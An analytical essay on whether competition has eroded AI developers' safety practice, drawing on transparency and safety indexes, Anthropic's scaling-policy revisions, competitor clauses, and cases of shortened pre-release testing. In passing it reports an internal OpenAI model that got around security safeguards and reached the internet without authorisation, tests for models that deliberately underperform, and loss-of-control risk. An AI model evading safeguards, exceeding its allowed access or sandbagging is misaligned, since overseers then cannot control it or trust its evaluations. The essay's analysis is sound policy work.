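The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies by how many of 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure they satisfy. The indicators include whether a company disclosed where its model's training data came from, whether it published the results of risk tests when it released the model, and whether it has a public policy to protect whistleblowers. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) then reported a fall to just under 41, which its abstract gives as 40. That edition is still the latest on the project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

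Between 2024 and 2025 the team kept nine indicators unchanged, altered 36 and added 55. Some are deliberately harder to meet. Previously, a company could earn a point with any clear description of its model's capabilities, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained the model to have. The set of companies also changed, and the newcomers Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney all scored 32 or less.

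The team also gathered information differently. In 2024 companies wrote their own reports for the index. In 2025 only seven did, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Company-written reports earn about twice as many points, partly because companies volunteer facts that an outsider could not find. Any one of these changes could have lowered the average even if no company became more secretive.

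Comparing the same companies over time removes one of these problems. Six appear in every edition.

| Company | 2023 score | 2025 score | Change since 2023 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 | down by less than 10 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 | −29 |

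All six companies scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, but their 2025 average of 43 was still above the 2023 average of 36. The rise since 2023 came from AI21 Labs and Amazon, which started with very low scores. The average for the other four, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, fell from 44.5 to about 38. This comparison is imperfect because the researchers wrote Anthropic's 2025 report themselves, which may have lowered its score.

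The cleanest test would compare the same companies on only the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues give examples from such a comparison but no total. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and in 2025 it named no provider. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta still says what type of chip it used but no longer how many. The companies disclosed less on these points, but we can't infer much from this about whether they test their models for danger.

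Most of the indicators have little to do with safety practice, so a company's total score can be a misleading measure of it. OpenAI's score of 35 is low largely because it satisfies at most 3 of the 34 indicators on data, computing and other inputs. It satisfies 60 percent of the indicators on risks and 80 percent of those on safeguards built into the model, the same as Anthropic. Meta satisfies 20 percent of the risk indicators and none of the safeguard indicators. Of the thirteen companies, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

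Disclosure improved in at least one area that matters for safety. Eight of the thirteen companies now describe how they protect their models from theft. Earlier research found that eleven of the sixteen companies that promised the Biden administration such protection had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the index, since some companies disclosed their measures in response to it.

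The companies' replies to the index also include a rare direct statement about competitive pressure. On 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic's recorded answer is that it withholds the information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google also cites trade secrets, along with the risk that bad actors could piece together how its models work. By the companies' own account, at least some secrecy is a response to rivals. This does not show that rivalry makes them test less, and competition does not always produce secrecy. IBM raised its score from 64 to 95 in a year and Writer went from 56 to 72, although both have plenty of competitors. Both sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want assurances about training data and risks because they take on some of those risks.

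### Grades from a panel of experts

The third measurement comes closest to judging safety practice as a whole. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven reviewers read evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew, and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them.

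The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* from half a year earlier.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
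| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 |

Seven of eight companies scored lower in summer 2026 than in winter 2025, and only Meta scored higher. Compared with summer 2025, however, six of seven companies scored higher and only xAI scored lower. Someone could therefore argue that safety is declining or improving by choosing which earlier edition to compare against.

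The latest changes in the top companies' scores are also too small to interpret. If seven reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a company from B to B-, the domain score drops by 0.3/7, or about 0.04, and the overall score by a sixth of that, or about 0.007. Anthropic's fall of 0.01 is about as large as the effect of that one change. OpenAI fell by 0.03, and the report lists its 2.28 as a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text.

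The risk assessment grades matter more because they cover the tests companies actually ran on their current models. Six of the eight companies' grades fell. Anthropic and OpenAI both went from B to C+, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai dropped to F. Google DeepMind stayed at C+, and Meta rose from D to D+. Of the results in the three measurements, these grades come closest to showing a decline in safety practice.

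Even so, a lower grade could mean either that a company tested less or that its testing failed to keep up with more capable models. The reviewers complained, for instance, that no company had tested the models in the index with human uplift trials, which measure how much AI helps people do something harmful. The same tests may earn a lower grade once a model can do more damage, in which case safety practice would have eroded relative to risk. Or the panel may have become stricter, although the institute tells reviewers to apply absolute standards.

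Two new indicators, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use of AI, explain little of the overall fall. Both are in the current harms domain, where six of the eight companies held steady or improved. Missing information may matter more for xAI, which fell by 0.52 and failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition. Taking part in the survey is also one of the indicators.

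The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause development near a danger threshold. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, because the panel also judged its framework the most detailed. The same revision can make a framework more thorough and less binding, so a grade that averages the two is a poor measure of either.

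Mistral, the only European company in the index, came last, with an F in every domain except information sharing. It has no earlier score for comparison. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- overall and DeepSeek an F. None of the four has published a safety framework, which guarantees poor marks in an index that relies heavily on documents. The Future of Life Institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the regulatory environment in China, not the companies' leadership on safety.

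Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raises an objection to the panel because the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share its concerns. Reviewers who worry about catastrophe may well grade harshly. That affects how far one should trust a C+ or an F, but it matters less for changes over time, since a panel that was equally harsh in both editions would still give higher grades to a company that improved. The panel was largely the same in the last two editions, and Robert Trager of Oxford was the only newcomer.

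Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It said its customers decide how to tune and deploy the models and can add the safety controls they need. It made a similar complaint to the news agency AFP, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. The argument has some merit for indicators such as whether a company stops customers from training away a model's safeguards, which is nearly impossible once customers have the model on their own computers. It has much less merit for whistleblower policies or for dangerous-capability tests before release. Those tests arguably matter more for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot take it back. Openness also doesn't explain why Mistral's score in the Transparency Index fell from 55 to 18, because the researchers assessed a closed model, Mistral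 Medium 3, that year.

### Decline without an identified cause

Together, the measurements support a limited version of the claim that safety practice has declined. Leading developers have loosened many specific promises, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all scored lower on disclosure in 2025 than in 2024. It is much less clear whether they do less safety work. The best evidence that they do is the drop in risk assessment grades, which covers half a year and rests on the judgement of a few people.

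The three measurements give conflicting results for Meta, which is a reason not to merge them into one trend. Meta had the largest fall of the six long-running companies in the Transparency Index, the lowest share of weakenings of any company in Zhu's study, and the only rise in the latest AI Safety Index. Timing partly explains the conflict, since the disclosure scores come from 2025 and Meta rewrote its framework in 2026. But a company can also publish a longer framework while saying less about how it built its models.

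The three results are less independent than they look. The institute's reviewers graded many of the same framework documents that Zhu coded, so their findings of weaker pause pledges rest largely on the same paragraphs. A company also scores lower on both indexes if it publishes less, even if it does as much testing as before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is no standardised data for tracking progress over time on fairness, privacy and explainability.

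The AI Safety Index's grades cannot test the explanations that people involved in it have offered for changes in company safety commitments. Russell, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, says that "the capabilities race has become more extreme" and that companies have backed away from earlier commitments. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that AI is "less regulated than sandwiches" and called for a regulator like the one that approves medicines. Falling grades would be consistent with competitive pressure, with weak regulation, or with a panel that had raised its expectations.

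Zhu's data allow a rough comparison between companies under more and less pressure. Microsoft and Naver, a South Korean internet company, have been less central to the race for the most capable model than the other five. If that race drove the weakening, their commitments should have weakened noticeably less, but 20 of their 28 changes to existing commitments (71 percent) were weakenings, compared with 76 percent for the others. The comparison is weak because 28 changes are few, Microsoft still faces competition, and only a summary of Naver's first framework is public. It does suggest that companies loosen first drafts for reasons other than a close rival, such as finding out which promises they can keep.

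Regulation could also lead a company to promise less. Microsoft used to promise a review every six months and now promises one every twelve, the longest interval allowed under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. In its changelog, Microsoft explains the new schedule as a way to "align with regulatory obligations". The case is minor, but the company lowered a voluntary standard to the level that a rule required, which one would not expect if weak rules were the whole problem.

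A few of the rewritten clauses are more informative about motive because they mention competitors, which shows that the company had its rivals in mind when it wrote them. A count of weakened commitments can't show that. OpenAI's second version allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, and Google DeepMind's third lets the company weigh the risk of its model relative to what competitors have released.

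## Promises to pause that came to depend on rivals

A competitor clause is a term in a safety framework that lets a developer relax a safeguard, or decline to add one, because of what its rivals do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has contained one since its first version in September 2023, which came before any other developer had a comparable framework. At first the clause was a narrow exception to a promise to stop if Anthropic could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic has since dropped that promise, and most of what it now says about delaying a model is conditional on what its rivals do.

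### The 2023 promise and its exceptions

The original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready, and it would pause if they weren't ready in time. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because models that dangerous were still several generations away. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, quote the company's description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. Both work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London.

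Under the first exception, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. In October 2024 the company widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the new wording, under which Anthropic might lower its own safeguards "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", but would then press the US government to regulate.

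Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy for reasons that had nothing to do with rivals. In the same revision it went from testing every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to put frequency ahead of quality. On 14 May 2025 it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security protect against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later it announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would have ASL-3 protection. In the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that the main danger was misuse by large numbers of users, not theft by the few employees capable of it. That may be right, but the timing also suggests that Anthropic narrowed the requirement because it would soon have to meet it.

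### What version 3.0 removed and added

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy.

| Subject | Before the rewrite | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without adequate safeguards, unless the competitor exception applies | No such promise |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a future level | Recommended to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A higher threshold, with a written case recommended to the whole industry |
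| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Reports on particular models | Also a Risk Report on all public models and some internal ones, every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Largely undefined higher levels | A roadmap of public but non-binding goals |

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were lax, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The company must bring in an outside reviewer for a Risk Report only if the report covers a model above the new research threshold and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold.

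Two weeks before the rewrite removed the entry-level research threshold, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its version history that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic still had to do some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, since it had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage by such models and published one for Opus 4.6.

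Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. An appendix sets out what the company will do about models that could replace its entire research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.

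The appendix contains no promise to delay when a close rival is careless, which is the situation people usually have in mind when they worry about a race. That worry matches the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes less care the closer the runner-up is. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and since April it has stated in the policy that it may do so, which leaves the decision entirely to the company.

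### Why Anthropic says it changed the policy

One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement of version 3.0 was that the capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models become available before such trials end. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but it's hard to persuade them with ambiguous results.

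Another reason was an anti-regulatory political climate, in which governments put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. Anthropic also argued that a company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels alone. RAND, an American research organisation, says a security standard meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers is "currently not possible".

None of these reasons is enough to explain dropping a promise to pause. Tests would be just as ambiguous for a developer with no rivals, and RAND's standard just as far out of reach. Anthropic's old policy already required it to stop if it could not build a safeguard. So the company needs another reason not to stop, and it argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability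 to do safety research. Anthropic's case for withdrawing the promise therefore rests mostly on competitive pressure that it expected in the future. It admits in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Williams and Freund mention another motive. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Competition would strengthen that incentive, but any developer that loses money by waiting would have it.

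Anthropic also says that the old policy worked in some respects. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material on weapons. It put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, on its own and at what it calls reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and some companies now use comparable classifiers. Anthropic is judging its own policy here, but the classifiers exist, and the company built them while competing hard with its rivals. That counts against any version of the pressure link in which competition always prevents companies from adopting safety measures.

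### Whether Anthropic broke a commitment

Critics say Anthropic presented the pause as binding and abandoned it when it became inconvenient. According to Williams and Freund, many people read the promise as binding, and the company failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says its biggest change is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Others maintain that the original commitment was stronger than "implied" suggests.

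While Anthropic's promise to pause stood, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn heavy public criticism and perhaps attention from regulators. A real pause would also have shown that Anthropic believed its own warnings. Williams and Freund doubt that there would be the same reaction if Anthropic used a Risk Report to call the risk unacceptably high and justify release anyway. They also worry that other developers will copy Anthropic's retreat without publishing similar reports.

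In Anthropic's defence, the promise always had an exception, the company kept its existing safeguards, and it changed the policy before reaching the levels at which it expected to be unable to comply. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. It seems fairer to say that Anthropic withdrew the commitment than that it violated it. But a promise to stop is only useful if it is still in force when stopping becomes difficult, and Anthropic withdrew this one before then.

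### Competitor clauses at other developers

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not. Williams and colleagues reproduce the following clauses.

| Developer and date | Key wording | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards stay "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
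| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Some measures work "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection" | It may lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model" | A model that only matches what others offer may not count as critical |

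OpenAI sets the most conditions on lowering its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it publicly, and share information showing that it is still more careful than the rival. Google DeepMind's conditions are vaguer. In February 2025 it went further than it does now, saying that adopting its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It deleted that line seven months later, so companies can narrow these clauses as well as widen them.

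Meta's original framework, since rewritten, made the comparison with other developers' models part of its definition of danger, so Meta might never have had a safeguard to lower. Read literally, the definition meant that if two developers released equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical, because each developer could say that the catastrophe would have happened without its own model. Williams and colleagues note that it's unclear how Meta applied the test.

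### Does matching a laxer rival add risk?

The argument for competitor clauses is clearest for deliberate misuse. If a rival has released a model that will help anyone make a pathogen, a terrorist whom a careful developer turns away can use the rival's model instead. The careful developer's safeguards then protect nobody, and the developer loses time and customers by keeping them.

Williams and colleagues object that a developer can rarely know enough about its rival to make this judgement. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet established whether the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. It would know far less about a rival's model, since the rival may exaggerate the model's capabilities in public and keep its safeguards secret. Safeguards that look different may also work equally well. A developer that overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates its safeguards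 will conclude that it may relax its own safeguards, and competitive pressure gives it a reason to make those mistakes.

Even with perfect information, the argument works for misuse only if the terrorist knows about the laxer model, can easily switch to it, and would get no more help from using both models than from using one. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold because models have different strengths.

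The argument is weaker still for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million with a safeguard and to one in 100,000 without it. A lax developer with 10 million users endangers 100 people, and a careful one with 50 million endangers 50. If the careful developer drops the safeguard to match its rival, it endangers 500, and the total rises from 150 to 600. These numbers are invented, but the total must rise whenever the safeguard works and the careful developer has users.

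The risk of losing control also grows with each badly controlled model. If one such model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, two have a combined chance of about 2 percent, or more if each makes the other's escape more likely. Competitor clauses are therefore easiest to defend when a dangerous model is already free for anyone to download and the only concern is misuse.

Individually reasonable decisions can also erode safety practice across the industry. One careless developer could lead all the others to relax at once, or each could add a little risk that looks acceptable beside the risk that already exists. OpenAI's condition limits how far its own safety practice can fall, but the whole industry could still end up only slightly safer than its most careless developer.

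Other industries do compare risks, but usually to set a minimum. European transport regulators apply the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also compare the developers to asbestos mine operators. If a worker has worked for five operators, and exposure at any two of their mines is enough to cause cancer, each operator can truthfully say that its own precautions would have changed nothing. Courts in some countries would hold all five liable anyway.

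### The calls to slow down in September 2026

If a developer can't pause because of its rivals, the obvious remedy is for them to slow down together. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for AI developers to do so. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, endorsed it within nine hours.

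Amodei attached the most detailed conditions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later summarised them: companies should give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry should jointly govern the pace, and the United States should seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei also said that any slowdown among democracies should not exceed their companies' lead over Chinese developers. Hassabis said that the details needed working through. Altman agreed on the need to pace development and said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

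David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was either a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, or an election stunt. President Trump said he would not slow AI down. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes the financial obstacles to slowing down. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years, and developers have to earn that money back while keeping customers from switching to cheaper open-weight models. Some people also doubt that outside evaluators are independent, because the evaluators share funders with the industry.

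Competition law is another obstacle. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on 18 September. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers need to show an agreement, because companies that independently choose to slow down don't break American antitrust law. Fear of such suits could still discourage developers from discussing a joint pause. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. If Altman is right, a developer can't easily blame antitrust law for its failure to act alone.

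Both companies have since delayed work on new models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In October Anthropic announced plans for a policy framework, due by 15 January 2027, on the pace of AI research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and make the model harder to steal. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve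 safety*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that caution is profitable, because the shares had traded for less than two weeks and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption.

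### How much the stated reasons prove

The competitor clauses show that companies had rivals in mind, but they are only weak evidence that rivals cause companies to do less safety work. A developer that has to relax a safeguard because of its rivals will say so, but one that just wants to release sooner might say the same, because it sounds better than admitting to wanting the revenue. Anthropic's history can be explained about as well without rivals. It loosened its insider-theft standard and its research threshold when its models were close to triggering the stricter requirements, and a developer without rivals might have done the same to save money.

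Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity. A developer that sincerely blames competition should want rules that bind everyone, because they would remove the problem. In March 2026 Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own argument required. By November Amodei was proposing a federal law with mandatory audits and limits on using AI to build stronger AI, and wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that complying with such a law should not protect companies from liability. An insincere developer would have less reason to ask for all this, but Sacks's suspicion could still be right, since large companies can often afford regulation more easily than small ones.

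The November delay also weakens Anthropic's argument in February that it could not commit to holding back regardless of what others did, since the company then held back without any promise that required it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China, so by Amodei's own estimate there was room for a longer delay. A leading developer evidently has some freedom to stop for a while despite competition.

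Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies that Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, and that it also speeds up the race by competing at the frontier, which would make it a source of the pressure it cites.

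Amodei wants a rule that would make every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. For now, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. This difference may be the most useful clue to the effect of competition, because a company that feared losing ground would accept a longer delay under a rule for everyone than it would impose on itself. But Anthropic describes the shorter wait as an experiment, and a cautious company might start with two weeks even if it had no rivals.

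## Safety testing under release deadlines

A developer has to decide how long to test each model it finishes, whereas it seldom has to decide whether to pause. Each extra week of testing gives a rival a chance to release first, so if competitive pressure erodes safety practice at all, the effect should appear in decisions about testing time.

### What testing before release consists of

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) illustrates the work that safety testing involves. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google considered how people might misuse the model, assessed it against danger thresholds, ran further sets of fixed questions and brought in independent testers. Google also examined whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed. It assessed cybersecurity separately.

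These jobs take very different amounts of time. A computer can put thousands of fixed questions to a model in hours. Elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, takes longer because testers have to build tools for the model, watch it fail, and work out whether the model or the tool was at fault. Human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work, take the longest. Anthropic found that they may still be running when a stronger model comes out.

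Outside testers do some of the safety testing. For GPT-5, OpenAI had them examine the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments and attack computer systems. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the time testers get ranges from none to more than 20 business days. Usually it is "days rather than weeks". With more time, they can design methods for the particular model, fix their mistakes and rerun tests. But the developer has to assign staff to supervise them and may have to postpone the release.

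A deadline can weaken safety testing and reporting in ways that are hard to see from outside. The developer can invite fewer testers, or give them an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) and then release a later version. It can also launch the model before publishing the system card.

Testing an early checkpoint gives testers a head start, but it becomes a shortcut if nobody repeats the important tests on the final version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. How long they had with each matters a good deal, but the public rarely learns this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

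### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester called the cut "reckless", and some researchers inside the company said it no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, OpenAI pointed to its updated safety framework.

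METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

The table adds cases at other companies. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case comes from Charnock and colleagues. The last three come from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that tracks breaches of company safety policies.

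| Date | Model | What happened | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's models in general | Days of testing for some outside testers, against six months for GPT-4 | Pointed to its updated framework |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | METR had less time than for the earlier o1 | Denied compromising on safety |
| March–April 2025 | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | System card about three weeks after the public could use the model | Called the release experimental |
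| July–August 2025 | xAI Grok 4 | System card about six weeks after launch | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had under a week | Anthropic disclosed the short period itself |
| August 2025 | xAI Grok Code Fast 1 | Released with a score of 71.9 percent on the MASK dishonesty test, one week after xAI set a limit of 50 percent | The limit did not apply to a coding model |
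| February 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | Rated a high cybersecurity risk, but released without the full safeguards against misaligned behaviour that critics say the framework required | The framework's wording was ambiguous |
| February 2026 | Google Gemini 3 Deep Think | Apparently a new model, available for seven days with only its predecessor's published evaluation | The old evaluation applied, and extra tests had confirmed the model was safe |

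The reported change at OpenAI is the only evidence here that compares testing at the same company over time, and the comparison is weak. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, released when OpenAI had few products to launch, and a smaller update might need less testing. Still, the drop from six months to under a week is large, and one of the people doing the testing called it reckless.

The late system cards are weaker evidence, because a company can test a model thoroughly and write up the results slowly. The delay meant nobody outside the company could check the tests before millions of people used the model, but it doesn't show how long the tests took. The same problem applies to Deep Think, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation after a material increase in performance. If Google's reply is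 accurate, it did evaluate the model again but didn't publish the results.

In two of the cases, more time would have changed nothing, because the companies already had the test results. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though its score broke the company's limit. xAI's next model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. Testing is also of limited use if a company can reinterpret its rules after seeing the results. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-5.3-Codex could be dangerous, and the dispute was over whether this finding required extra safeguards. OpenAI argued that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act alone over long periods, an ability it admitted it had no robust way to measure.

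### How far rivals explain the cases

Gallagher, City AM, and Williams and Scurrell (2026) in *The Watchtower Imperative* all blame competition for squeezing safety work, but none of them compares testing times under more and less competition. There is plenty of circumstantial evidence. For example, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models in the first week of September 2026. The releases may have clustered because the companies watch each other, or because they all wanted to launch after the summer holidays.

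Gallagher quotes Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky as saying that the company's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since the alternative could be a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a deadline can affect how people interpret test results as well as how long they spend testing, and the number of testing days measures only the second effect.

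### Models that companies held back

Companies have also delayed or restricted models when they could have released them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations were to use the model to secure their software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. That month, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

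On 30 September, Google similarly said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Both companies made these decisions themselves, whereas the US government requested the limits on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026).

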